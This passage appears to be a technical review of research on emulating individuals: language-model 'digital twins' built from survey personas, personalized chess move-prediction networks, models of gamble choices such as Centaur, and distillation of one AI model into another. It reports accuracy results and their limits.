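Researchers usually prompt the model without changing its weights. The prompt contains a description of the person, called a persona, followed by a new question and an instruction to answer as that person would. The persona may be a few demographic facts, an interview transcript, or a list of the person's answers to earlier questions. Many papers call the resulting emulator a digital twin.

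The format of the persona affects accuracy. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) compared full lists of past answers with written summaries of the same answers. The lists gave higher accuracy for all three models tested, by up to 9.8 percentage points, but used almost three times as many tokens (word pieces). The summaries lost detail. For example, one woman had chosen the lowest point on a six-point scale for a statement about getting annoyed when others take her attention away, but her summary recorded only that she doesn't get annoyed.

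Fine-tuning instead changes the model's weights by training it further on recorded answers. In the main examples below, researchers trained the model on the pooled answers of many people and still supplied a persona with each question.

### Two-hour interviews with 1,000 people

The best-known test is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, the 2024 version of the study by Park and colleagues. They recruited 1,052 people chosen to represent the US population, and each talked with an AI interviewer for two hours. The interviewer followed a script that sociologists had written about people's life stories and views on current issues, and made up follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words, and the emulator's prompt contained that person's whole transcript.

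Participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, and answered them again two weeks later. The emulators matched 68.85% of the participants' answers, while the participants gave the same answer both times 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's main result of 85%.

Much of that 85% requires no interview. Emulators given only age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71% of the participants' self-consistency, and always giving the most common answer would reach nearly 75%. The interviews therefore added roughly 10 to 15 points.

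A short interview provided much of this gain. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes, the score fell only from 85% to 79%. Reducing the full transcripts to bullet points lowered the score to 83%, so the emulators relied mainly on the facts and opinions in the interviews and very little on how the participants spoke.

The interviews helped less in predicting behavior. The emulators' errors were no smaller with interviews than with demographic facts alone in five economic games, where participants decided how much real money to share, contribute or entrust to others.

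The emulators also reproduced the results of five psychology experiments, showing the same four effects as the participants and, like them, not showing the fifth. But they exaggerated the effects. In one experiment, the difference between the two groups was 0.33 standard deviations among the participants and 2.97 among their emulators. This is probably because the emulators differed too little from one another, which makes the same difference between groups equal to more standard deviations.

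### Twin-2K-500 and a test on new questions

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a public dataset for building and testing such emulators. The researchers asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three waves, including 279 about personality, 85 that tested cognitive abilities and 34 about economic preferences. A fourth wave repeated 88 of the questions, so researchers can estimate how consistent each person's answers are.

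Emulators built from these records reached 72% accuracy on questions left out of the personas, or 88% of the participants' own consistency. But many of those questions came from famous experiments, and the results might have been in the language model's training data.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) therefore ran 19 new studies on the same people and their emulators. They describe the results in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, an earlier version of *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*. The studies covered topics such as privacy, luxury goods, news and job applications, and measured 164 outcomes.

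Average accuracy, measured by closeness on the answer scale, was 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. According to figures that Kinzinger and Hartmann quote from the study, a model with an empty persona scored 0.734 and one with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746. Hundreds of further answers about each person thus raised accuracy by 0.002, which was not statistically significant.

Peng and colleagues also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation across people between the emulators' answers and the participants' answers. It averaged 0.197, which corresponds to about 4% of the variance between people, and was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. The emulators' answers therefore reflected differences between people, but only slightly.

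Extra records improved this second measure. For one outcome, a rating of lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographic facts to 0.555 with the full persona, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The full persona also did not improve estimates of the average human answer. The emulators missed that average by about 0.35 standard deviations, which is roughly the error to expect from asking ten people.

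### Why high accuracy requires little knowledge of the individual

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains these results by converting each answer to a scale from 0 to 100 and splitting it into four parts. The item mean is the average human answer to a question. The person signal is how far an individual's answers lie above or below average across all questions. The person-by-item signal is whatever else stays the same when the individual answers that question again, and noise is what changes.

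Here is how the parts might add up for one respondent:

| Question | Item mean | Person signal | Person-by-item signal | Noise | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you support a carbon tax? | 50 | +5 | +20 | +5 | 80 |
| Do you like jazz? | 60 | +5 | −25 | −10 | 30 |
| Do you trust strangers? | 40 | +5 | +5 | −5 | 45 |

If this respondent answered the questions again a month later, only the noise would change. An emulator that always gave the item mean, which requires no information about the respondent, would answer 50, 60 and 40. Its errors would be 30, 30 and 5 points, or about 22 on average, which is an accuracy of 78 out of 100.

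Ahn and colleagues compared this item-mean baseline with published emulators on four datasets: the mega-study, Twin-2K-500, ANES (a survey of American political attitudes) and SocSci210 (a collection of 210 social science experiments). The baseline predicted better in every comparison. The last column of the table shows how well the emulators predicted people's deviations from the item mean. Ahn and colleagues calculated this by subtracting the item mean from both the human and the emulated answers, then squaring the correlation between the results.

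| Dataset | Emulator's accuracy | Item-mean accuracy | Variance in deviations that the emulator explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The small percentages in the last column reflect real information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues shuffled the mega-study's predictions among participants 10,000 times, the shuffled predictions never explained more than 0.036% of the variance.

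The comparison is unfair in one way, because the baseline uses other people's answers to the same question and the emulators generally don't. A researcher can't calculate an item mean for a question that nobody has answered. The baseline is still the right test of the claim that an emulator reproduces a specific person, since an emulator can match or approach it by predicting what most people would answer.

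Knowledge of the individual also has little room to raise accuracy. On Twin-2K-500, the item mean, which ignores the individual, scored 75.6, and participants' own answers from about four weeks earlier scored only six points higher, at 81.6. An emulator that distinguishes people well can lose that advantage if its average predictions are a few points off.

### How much of the individual the models capture

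Using the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500, Ahn and colleagues found that 61.2% of the variance in people's deviations was stable, and so could be captured, while 38.8% was noise. Of the stable part, 54.8 percentage points were person-by-item signal and only 6.4 were person signal. Respondents therefore differ mostly in how they react to particular questions, and much less in a general tendency to give high or low answers.

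The emulator, which used GPT-4.1-mini, recovered about a third of the person signal but only about a tenth of the person-by-item signal. Participants' own earlier answers to the same questions, which the model never saw, recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal. They did not recover all of it because they also contained noise. Each had 54.8 points of person-by-item signal and about 37.5 points of noise, so the expected recovery is 54.8 / (54.8 + 37.5), or 59%.

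More detailed personas improved predictions, but slowly. In the mega-study, GPT-4.1 explained 0.10% of the variance in deviations with an empty persona, 2.19% with 14 demographic facts and 4.44% with the full record of about 500 answers. The full record had about 35 times as many answers as the demographic persona but explained only about twice as much variance. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, DeepSeek or either of two Gemini models increased the variance explained. The comparison leaves out the strongest current models because Ahn and colleagues scored predictions that Peng and colleagues had released.

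The low scores might mean that the records lack the relevant information, or that the model fails to use it. To help separate these explanations, Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression to the same records. For each question, they trained the regression on some participants' records and answers, then used it to predict other participants' answers from their records. It explained 9.00% of the variance in the mega-study and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.44% and 5.28% for the language models.

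The next table puts these Twin-2K-500 results on one scale. The third row is the square of 0.612, the correlation between participants' first and second answers. The fourth row is calculated by assuming that the noise on each occasion is independent and that the person doesn't change.

| Data used to predict a person's answer | Variance in deviations explained |
|---|---|
| The person's other records, read by a language model | 5.3% |
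| The same records, plus other people's answers to the question | 15.4% |
| One earlier answer by the person to the same question | 37% |
| The average of five such answers | 54% |
| Limit set by noise | 61.2% |

So the regression extracted almost three times as much useful information from the records as the language model. The language model has to guess how, for example, a personality score relates to the chance of paying more for a calculator, while the regression can learn the relationship from data. But the regression reached only a quarter of the limit. The remaining information was either missing from the records or present in a form that a weighted sum of answers couldn't capture.

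Peng and colleagues estimated that XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning model that combines many decision trees, would need to be trained on about 180 participants' answers for the outcome of interest to match the language-model emulators' correlation. A language model can therefore be useful when nobody has answered a question but lose its advantage once a few hundred people have.

### What fine-tuning changed

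Fine-tuning on human answers made individual predictions worse in both cases that Ahn and colleagues could compare directly. In the first case, Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on participants' answers to Twin-2K-500 and tested it on the mega-study. For the median question, the spread of its answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 points of the variance, so the variation in its answers was less closely tied to the right people. The average gap between emulated and human item means also grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points.

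The second case was a smaller model that Toubia and colleagues had lightly fine-tuned on 500 personas. The signal it recovered fell from 5.7 to 0.5 points.

A model trained on 170 of the experiments in SocSci210 explained 7.57% of the variance in deviations within those experiments, but only 0.73% in 40 experiments it hadn't trained on. GPT-4o-mini, with no such training, explained 1.77% in those 40. The fine-tuned model had learned how people differ on the questions in its training data, and this didn't carry over to other questions.

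Better fine-tuning might still improve these results. Peng and colleagues reported that their model became worse at following instructions, which could account for some of its errors. The regression's success also suggests that training on other people's answers to the target question would help, because the regression used those answers.

A model's own knowledge and tendencies can also override its persona, and the emulator is then a poor guide to when the person would make a mistake. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave six language models personas from Twin-2K-500 and tested them on tasks that reveal common errors of judgment. In one task, people estimate the number of African countries after seeing a high or low number, which normally pulls their estimates toward it. Emulators built on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95%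 of cases. In a scenario about a risky vaccine, about 45% of people typically refuse it, but the five models with reported figures refused it only 0.2% to 9.4% of the time.

### The German panel

Kinzinger and Hartmann obtained much better results from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households since 1984. They took 949 questions from the 2023 wave, which cover work, housing, income, health, family, migration and attitudes. Of these, 38 recorded demographic facts. They randomly divided the other 911 into 728 that could go into the personas and 183 for testing.

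They then built emulators of 500 respondents, giving the model more and more of each person's answers. The table shows results for two of their three models, Qwen 3 and Gemma 4. Both received lists of past answers and reasoned before replying.

| Known answers per person | Qwen 3 accuracy | Qwen 3 correlation | Gemma 4 accuracy | Gemma 4 correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0.717 | 0.299 | 0.748 | 0.362 |
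| 220 | 0.707 | 0.359 | 0.705 | 0.337 |
| 402 | 0.735 | 0.468 | 0.755 | 0.454 |
| 584 | 0.753 | 0.565 | 0.772 | 0.542 |
| 766 | 0.767 | 0.590 | 0.788 | 0.502 |

Gemma 4 reached the highest accuracy in the study, 0.788, and Qwen 3 the highest correlation, 0.590. As in the mega-study, extra data raised correlation more than accuracy. Going from 38 to 766 known answers raised accuracy by an average of 5.2 percentage points and correlation by an average of 0.219 across all models and prompt formats.

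The first 182 additional answers left average accuracy unchanged and noticeably lowered it in some settings, including the Gemma 4 results in the table. The next two batches of 182 produced most of the improvement. The last batch added only 0.006 to the average correlation.

The order of the questions doesn't seem to explain the flattening. Kinzinger and Hartmann had put the questions with the most varied answers first, which might have left the least informative for last, but the curves were statistically indistinguishable when they added questions in random order. The flattening could mean that the emulators had reached the noise ceiling, or equally that the models had difficulty using such long prompts. This test can't show whether they reached the ceiling, because it included no repeated answers from which to estimate one.

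Personal records also raised accuracy much more than in the mega-study. When Qwen 3 answered without reasoning first, it scored about 0.65 with an empty persona and 0.762 with all 766 known answers, a gain of 10.8 points, compared with 1.4 in the mega-study. Additional answers helped most on the questions where the empty persona did worst. Going from 38 to 766 known answers raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest third of questions but only 2.2 on the easiest third, since the emulators already scored close to 90% there with demographic facts.

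Kinzinger and Hartmann didn't compare their emulators with a baseline that predicts each item's mean for everyone, so their accuracy of 0.788 might not beat it. Their correlations across people are stronger evidence, because that baseline can't produce them. A correlation of 0.59 corresponds to about 35% of the variance between people, roughly nine times the figure for the mega-study.

### How closely the known answers relate to the question

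The two studies differ in how closely the personas relate to the test questions. In the German panel, personas and test questions came from the same pool, so for most test questions the known answers included some on the same subject. If a respondent's persona mentions mortgage payments, an emulator can easily predict whether the respondent owns a home. The mega-study's personas contained mostly personality scales, cognitive tests and economic choices, but its test questions were about things like sharing a particular news article.

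Results within Twin-2K-500 support this explanation. On ten questions about whether participants themselves supported certain policies, the language model recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 points of stable person-by-item signal, or about a quarter. The personas included political party and ideology, which are closely related to such views. On 29 questions outside the policy task, the model recovered 0.4 of 49.7 points, or less than 1%.

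Data about a person doesn't always help much in predicting their answers to other questions on the same subject. Participants also estimated what percentage of the public supported each of the same ten policies, and on these estimates the model recovered only 1.5 points out of 33.9. Party affiliation predicts someone's own view of a policy well, but apparently predicts much less about how popular they believe it to be. The two sets of questions used different answer scales, which may account for some of the gap.

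Zhang and Ma tested relevance more directly by varying the personas while emulators predicted people's answers to the same personality questionnaire. Personas with only the answers most relevant to the personality traits performed nearly as well as the full record, and occasionally better. Demographic facts alone did clearly worse. Most of the full record was therefore unnecessary for these questions, as long as the researcher knew which part to keep.

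Relevance can also explain why a larger number of randomly chosen answers helped in the German panel. Suppose three of the 728 available answers are closely related to a test question. A random quarter of the answers includes at least one of them 58% of the time, half includes one 88% of the time, and three-quarters 98% of the time. A researcher who doesn't know what the emulator will have to answer can therefore improve the odds of having a related answer by collecting more. The measured gains took more answers to appear than this calculation predicts, so including one related answer probably doesn't fully explain them.

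Related answers don't explain all of the difference between the studies. With only 38 demographic facts, the German emulators had correlations between 0.25 and 0.36, higher than the mega-study's 0.197 with about 500 answers. Many of the German questions concern circumstances such as employment and income, which are easier to infer from basic facts than reactions to a new scenario. The panel also includes many refugees and recent migrants, whose circumstances may differ sharply from those of other residents, and larger differences between people are easier to predict. Related answers are a better explanation for the rise from about 0.3 to 0.59 than for the high starting point. Leaving a whole subject, such as housing, out of the personas and then testing on it would show how much of the rise depends on related answers.

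### Which records are worth collecting

Records about individuals help little in estimating a population's average answer to a question, but a small sample of real answers to that question helps a lot. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) simulated answers to three survey questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court, using two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning. The resulting averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on the method.

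They then used real answers from 100 people to correct the estimates. The correction compares each person's real answer with the emulated one and adjusts the simulated average by the typical difference, giving the simulation less weight when it predicts poorly. The average error fell to between 3% and 5%. The simulation added little to the 100 real answers, because the corrected estimate was at best as precise as one from 114 real answers alone. When the number of human answers is fixed, Krsteski and colleagues recommend using most of them for correction instead of fine-tuning.

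An emulator of one person needs that person's answers to questions like those it will be asked. For a code reviewer, past verdicts on similar changes should help far more than a personality test or a two-hour interview about her life. Other reviewers' verdicts on the same changes would also help, because they show which facts about a reviewer predict her decisions. An interview may still be the best choice if nobody knows in advance which questions the emulator will be asked, since it covers many subjects quickly.

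A researcher who can collect 500 answers from a person has to decide whether to repeat any questions. Based on the figures for Twin-2K-500, one earlier answer explains about 37% of the variance in later deviations on that question, and five explain about 54%. Suppose the emulator will face each of 500 questions equally often. Asking every question once would explain about 37% of the variance on average. Asking 100 of them five times would explain about 54% on those and perhaps 5% to 15% on the other 400, or about 15% to 23% overall. The researcher should therefore cover many questions and repeat only enough of them to estimate the noise.

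An overseer rarely judges the same case twice, so her emulator has to rely on her judgments of similar cases. The faster its accuracy falls as the cases become less similar, the more kinds of case her records must cover. None of these studies measured how fast it falls.

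## Chess players and choice experiments: accuracy with thousands of recorded decisions

Surveys rarely provide more than about a thousand answers from one person. Online chess sites have records of people who each made hundreds of thousands of decisions, and psychologists have pooled millions of choices from laboratory experiments. Researchers can use these records to track how an emulator's accuracy changes with far more data than surveys provide.

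### Why chess suits the question

Lichess, a free chess site, records every position a player faces, the move they choose and the time left on their clock. It also gives each player a rating, so researchers can compare a person with others of the same strength. The best move depends only on the position and a few details, such as whether a player may still castle, but human choices also depend on earlier moves because players form plans and follow them.

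The usual measure of fidelity is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions from real games in which the emulator's first choice is the move the person played. Researchers generally leave out each player's first five moves, which people often know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds left on the clock. Errors can't compound in this test, because the emulator always predicts from a position the person reached in the real game.

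### Predicting moves from a player's rating

Programmers used to imitate weaker players by limiting how far ahead a strong chess program could search. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) found that this works poorly. Versions of Stockfish, a leading program, matched 33% to 41% of human moves. Leela, an open-source program that learned by playing itself, matched at most 46%.

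Maia is a set of nine neural networks trained on human chess games to predict players' moves. Each network learned from 12 million games by players in a single 100-point rating band, with the bands ranging from 1100 to 1900. The networks' accuracy peaked at about 51% to 53%, each on players with ratings close to those in its training data. Adding the previous six moves by each player to the input raised accuracy by about three percentage points. Adding search lowered it by 5 to 10 points.

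Population models have improved since then. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, a single network for all ratings with a design suited to the geometry of the board. It matches 57.1% of players' moves on a test set where the original Maia networks match 51.6%. This gain required no information about individual players beyond their ratings and the current game.

### Training on one player's games

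In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) started with the Maia network for 1900-rated players and trained a separate copy on the games of each of 400 people, all of whom had played at least 20,000 games. The individual models predicted each player's moves more accurately than the best population model for that player, by 4 to 5 percentage points on average.

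They also tried players with fewer games. The table compares the individual models with the Maia network closest to each player's rating.

| Games played | Nearest Maia | Individual model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 30,000 | 52.0% | 56.7% | +4.7 |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

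Training on 1,000 of an individual player's games made predictions worse. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which the network learns chance patterns in a small sample. Training starts to improve predictions somewhere between 1,000 and 5,000 games. Each game provides about 40 usable decisions, so 5,000 games provide about 200,000.

From 5,000 games to 40,000, each doubling added about one point of accuracy, and the curve hadn't begun to flatten. At that rate, another five points would take about 1.3 million games, or more than a century of full-time play at 12 minutes a game. But each row describes different people, so the table only approximates one person's learning curve.

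The individual models kept their lead even after 15 moves by each player, when only 0.02% of positions had appeared in the training games, so they weren't just memorizing openings. They were also better at predicting serious mistakes. Early attempts to apply the method to grandmasters didn't produce the same gains.

The models could also identify players. The researchers ran every individual model on 100 games by one of the 400 people and chose the model with the most correct predictions, which belonged to the right person 98% of the time. A model was typically about five percentage points more accurate on its own player than on others. Over the roughly 4,000 decisions in 100 games, chance moves a measured accuracy of 50% by only about 0.8 points, so a five-point lead stands out. The same models still got more than 40% of moves after the opening wrong, so identifying a person is much easier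 than predicting their moves.

### Maia4All and the use of other players' records

Few people have played 5,000 games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) presents Maia4All, which is designed to need as few as 20 games from a new player. It starts from Maia-2, a network that covers all ratings. Maia-2 represents each of 11 rating bands by an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that it uses along with the position.

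The first step adds individual differences to the network. Tang and colleagues chose 100 very active players from each band as prototypes and gave each of the 1,100 its own embedding. They then trained the network and the embeddings together on up to 100,000 positions (about 2,500 games) per prototype.

In the second step, another network learns to recognize which prototype made a given set of moves. Given a new player's moves, it estimates how closely they resemble each prototype's. The new player's starting embedding is a weighted average of the closest prototypes' embeddings.

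The last step adjusts only the 128 numbers in that embedding to fit the new player's moves. The table shows move-matching accuracy on 110 players who weren't prototypes.

| Method | 20 games | 500 games |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest Maia, no individual training | 51.32% | 51.32% |
| Maia-2, no individual training | 51.46% | 51.46% |
| Maia-2 with an adjusted embedding | 51.89% | 51.95% |
| Prototype-trained network, starting from the player's rating | 52.49% | 53.08% |
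| Prototype-trained network, starting from similar prototypes | 53.22% | 53.65% |

With 20 games, the full method gained 1.8 points over Maia-2, the same gain that the earlier method got over Maia from 5,000 games. Tang and colleagues therefore call it 250 times as data-efficient. That ratio holds only for about the first two points of gain. Using 25 times as many games added 0.4 points, and with 2,500 games the method was a little over 2.5 points ahead of the original Maia. The earlier method gained 5.2 points from 40,000 games, but Tang and colleagues didn't test theirs with that many.

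The 20 games are also a tiny part of the data. The prototypes contributed up to 110 million positions (about 2.75 million games), or 137,500 times as many as the new player supplied, not counting the games used to train Maia-2. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes another method that shares small trainable modules among players. That method used about 244 million games from 47,800 people, an average of over 5,000 each.

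Some of the gain from 20 games may not reflect the individual player. Training on prototypes changed the network so much that the old rating-band embeddings no longer suited it, and with those embeddings its accuracy fell to 50.08%, below Maia-2. Adjusting the embedding on a player's 20 games raised accuracy to 52.49%, but part of that rise could come from repairing the mismatch. Testing the network with each new player given the average embedding of the prototypes in their rating band would show how large that part is. Starting from similar prototypes, without further adjustment, gave 51.67%, only 0.2 points above Maia-2.

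How much of the model it was best to adjust depended on how many games the player had. With 20 games, changing only the embedding gave 53.22% accuracy, compared with 52.97% for retraining the whole network. With 500 games, retraining everything was slightly better, at 53.95% compared with 53.65%.

Tang and colleagues also tried the method on writing style, using 100 prolific authors as prototypes and about 2,000 word pieces from each new author. Starting from similar prototypes improved word prediction for 22 of 30 new authors and made it worse for the other eight.

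### Whether matching moves captures a style

A player may have several reasonable moves in a position and choose differently among them on different days. Move-matching gives an emulator credit only for the move the player made that day. Tang and colleagues note that this keeps the highest achievable accuracy for amateurs far below 100%, but they don't estimate that limit. Few positions recur after the opening, so researchers can't easily use ordinary games to measure how often a player makes the same move when facing the same position again.

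Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, propose comparing distributions of moves instead. They placed each move on a two-dimensional map, based on the board before and after the move, and divided the map into 225 cells. They compared how often the player's and the emulator's moves fell in each cell. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

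They gave Maia-2 an embedding for each of 16 chess champions and tested it with and without a search of possible continuations.

| Model | Move-matching accuracy | Divergence from the player's games |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Maia-2 with the player's embedding | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| The same with search | 26.3% | 0.101 |
| The player's own held-out games | – | 0.046 |

The two measures give completely different results for search. Sogliuzzo and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy is an incomplete measure of style, but caution that search may simply smooth the distribution of moves. An emulator can also score well on a coarse map by playing the right mixture of moves in the wrong positions. The lowest divergence between any two champions was 0.101, so the best emulators were on average only as close to their targets as the two most similar champions were to each other.

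The comparison also disadvantages the versions without search, because they always played their most likely move. Sampling moves from their probabilities would restore some variety and show whether search adds anything beyond that.

In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) modeled eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, using only their games against players outside the group. The emulators then played whole games against each other, and Hanna compared the results with 1,609 real games between the same players. Unlike in the move-matching test, an emulator's own moves determine what it faces next.

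Hanna tried two ways of personalizing a shared network. Replacing its rating embedding with one for the individual player mainly brought the rates of wins, draws and losses closer to the real ones. Adjusting the scores of the five most likely moves mainly made the openings more like the player's own. With the second method, pairing each of the eight emulators with its own player matched the real openings better than any of the other 40,319 possible pairings. The emulators had therefore learned something specific to each player that carried over to opponents missing from their training data. But an emulator that reproduced a player's openings didn't necessarily reproduce their results. Hanna also used Stockfish to make poor moves less likely, so the games don't show how the emulators would have played without it.

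### Choices between gambles

Chess researchers began with flexible neural networks because they had millions of games. Psychologists who study choices between gambles had at most a few hundred problems and relied on theories with few adjustable parameters.

A typical problem offers an 80% chance of $4 or a certain $3. The gamble is worth more on average, at $3.20, but a person may still prefer the certain $3. Expected utility theory explains this by giving each payoff x a subjective value u(x). The value of a gamble is then

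V = Σ u(x) × p

where p is the probability of each payoff. If u is the square root, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the certain payment is worth about 1.73. Prospect theory also replaces p with a subjective weight, which can make people treat small chances as larger than they are.

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on 9,831 such problems, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They used neural networks to learn the best version of each theory and compared these with a network that had no theory built in. They measured how often each model predicted the option that most participants preferred on new problems.

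Expected utility theory with a learned utility function was 81.4% accurate, compared with 82.3% for prospect theory with learned functions and 84.8% for the unrestricted network. Unlike the two theories, the network could reflect that people value a gamble differently depending on what else is on offer.

The ranking of the models depended on the amount of data. With as few problems as earlier studies had, theories written by researchers predicted better than the unrestricted network. The best of these theories was BEAST, which combines a gamble's average payoff with four kinds of simulated outcomes. The network overtook BEAST as the number of training problems approached 9,000. The modern version of prospect theory beat the original on small datasets but did slightly worse on large ones. Peterson and colleagues suggest that small datasets may have kept psychological theories simple.

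They then built a model that combines two subjective value functions and two ways of weighting probabilities, and learns when to use each. It was 84.2% accurate and needed less data than the unrestricted network. Theory was still useful with a large dataset, as long as it allowed for the ways people actually choose.

Most of this work predicts what share of people choose each option. To predict individuals, Peterson and colleagues adjusted the combined model to each participant's choices. Its mean squared error on new choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard form of prospect theory. Both models were tuned to each individual, so the difference measures the benefit of a better general model rather than the value of a person's records.

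### Centaur

Centaur applies the population approach to many kinds of experiment at once. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, assembled Psych-101, a dataset of 160 psychology experiments described in ordinary text, with 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices. The experiments include memory tests, gambles and games in which people learn which slot machine pays best. Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, fine-tuned on this dataset to predict each response from the instructions and the participant's earlier responses.

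Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. Its average log loss per response was 0.44 (lower is better), compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for cognitive models designed for particular tasks. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57% for the response the participant actually gave. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment.

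Further tests changed the experiments themselves.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines, where similar training tasks had two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The first two results show that training on human choices helps beyond the exact tasks used in training. The third is less impressive because Centaur improved on Llama but may have done little or no better than guessing. The questions came from the US law school admission test, which normally offers five answers. If the experiment kept that format, guessing uniformly would score 1.61, about as well as Centaur did. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur also predicted behavior well in six other kinds of experiment it hadn't trained on, including moral decisions and economic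 games.

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* questions whether Centaur's success depends on the tasks at all. One possible shortcut is to predict from the participant's earlier choices. If a person repeats their last choice 80% of the time, a model that predicts from this habit alone scores 0.50, which would beat the specialized models' average. Removing the instructions and outcomes while keeping the earlier choices would show how much Centaur relies on such habits. An emulator could legitimately use them, but they would predict poorly if the task changed and the habits no longer applied.

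Other critics accept the predictions but reject what Binz and colleagues conclude from them. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behavior without modeling cognition, since it proposes no mechanism and could probably fit any data with statistical regularities. *Centaur: A model without a theory* praises the dataset but disputes the model's contribution to theory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to treating matching behavior as evidence of matching underlying processes. Han and colleagues' comparisons of vision networks support this objection, because networks with the wrong structure sometimes predicted responses best.

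Binz and colleagues anticipated resistance in the original article and addressed some of these points. They call a unified theory the next step, so they concede that Centaur isn't one yet. They also show how Centaur could help to build theories. In an experiment on choosing between products, they looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple theory didn't. They then revised the theory to cover those choices, and it fit as well as Centaur while remaining easy to understand.

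They also found that Centaur predicted human responses in economic games with 64% accuracy, but an artificial agent's responses with only 35%. Human participants similarly predict other people better than they predict the agent. Centaur's result shows that its predictions are specific to people, but it doesn't answer the criticism that the same method could fit any regular data, because nobody had trained Centaur on the artificial agent.

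Centaur is still mainly a population model. Psych-101 averages only about 178 choices per participant, and Binz and colleagues list individual differences among its gaps. They hope to add information such as age and personality, but the survey results suggest this would help only modestly, since most stable differences between respondents were in how they reacted to particular questions (person-by-item signal).

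### How much the individual's own records add

Much of every chess player's behavior is common to other players. The Maia networks for 1100-rated and 1900-rated players choose the same move 65% of the time, despite the large difference in strength between those players. Many positions have an obvious move, such as recapturing a piece, and an emulator can predict it without any records of the individual player.

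Adding an individual's own records improves on the population model slowly. With 40,000 games, the individual models raised accuracy from 52.8% to 58.0%, which removed about 11% of the population model's errors. Some of the remaining errors are noise that no emulator could remove. Shared cores gave a similar advantage in modeling new mice, but the new animal's recordings were needed mainly to locate each neuron's place in a common system, while a chess player's records are needed to infer preferences across a vast number of positions.

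These figures give a rough sense of what it might take to emulate a code reviewer. If she gives 20 verdicts a day, or 5,000 a year, she would need 40 years to make as many decisions as there are in 5,000 chess games. The 800 decisions that Maia4All used would take her only eight weeks, but each prototype with 100,000 decisions would take another reviewer 20 years. A company could pool shorter records from many reviewers instead, though Tang and colleagues didn't test prototypes with so little data. A verdict on code may also reveal more than a chess move, especially if the reviewer explains it.

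## AI models trained to copy other AI models

Copying one AI model with another is the cleanest test of how a copy's fidelity grows with data. Unlike a person, the target model can answer a million questions in days, and its weights stay fixed. A researcher can also choose every input and repeat it often enough to measure how much the answers vary.

Some target models also reveal the probability of each possible response, so a single query is enough to learn it. Otherwise, estimating a probability of 10% to within one percentage point takes about 3,500 sampled answers.

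In distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs, the target agent is the teacher and the emulator is the student. In hard distillation, the student learns only from the words the teacher chose. In soft distillation, it learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities by minimizing

loss = − Σ p(y | x) × log q(y | x)

where p and q are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each possible next word y after the text x. The loss is lowest when q equals p. Developers often divide both models' raw scores by a number above 1, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. This makes the student pay more attention to the teacher's less likely answers.

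### Agreement with the teacher

Most developers distill a model to get a smaller one that does a task well, so they report task scores. A high task score doesn't show that the smaller model gives the same answers as the original. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly may agree on only 80% of them if they make their mistakes on different questions.

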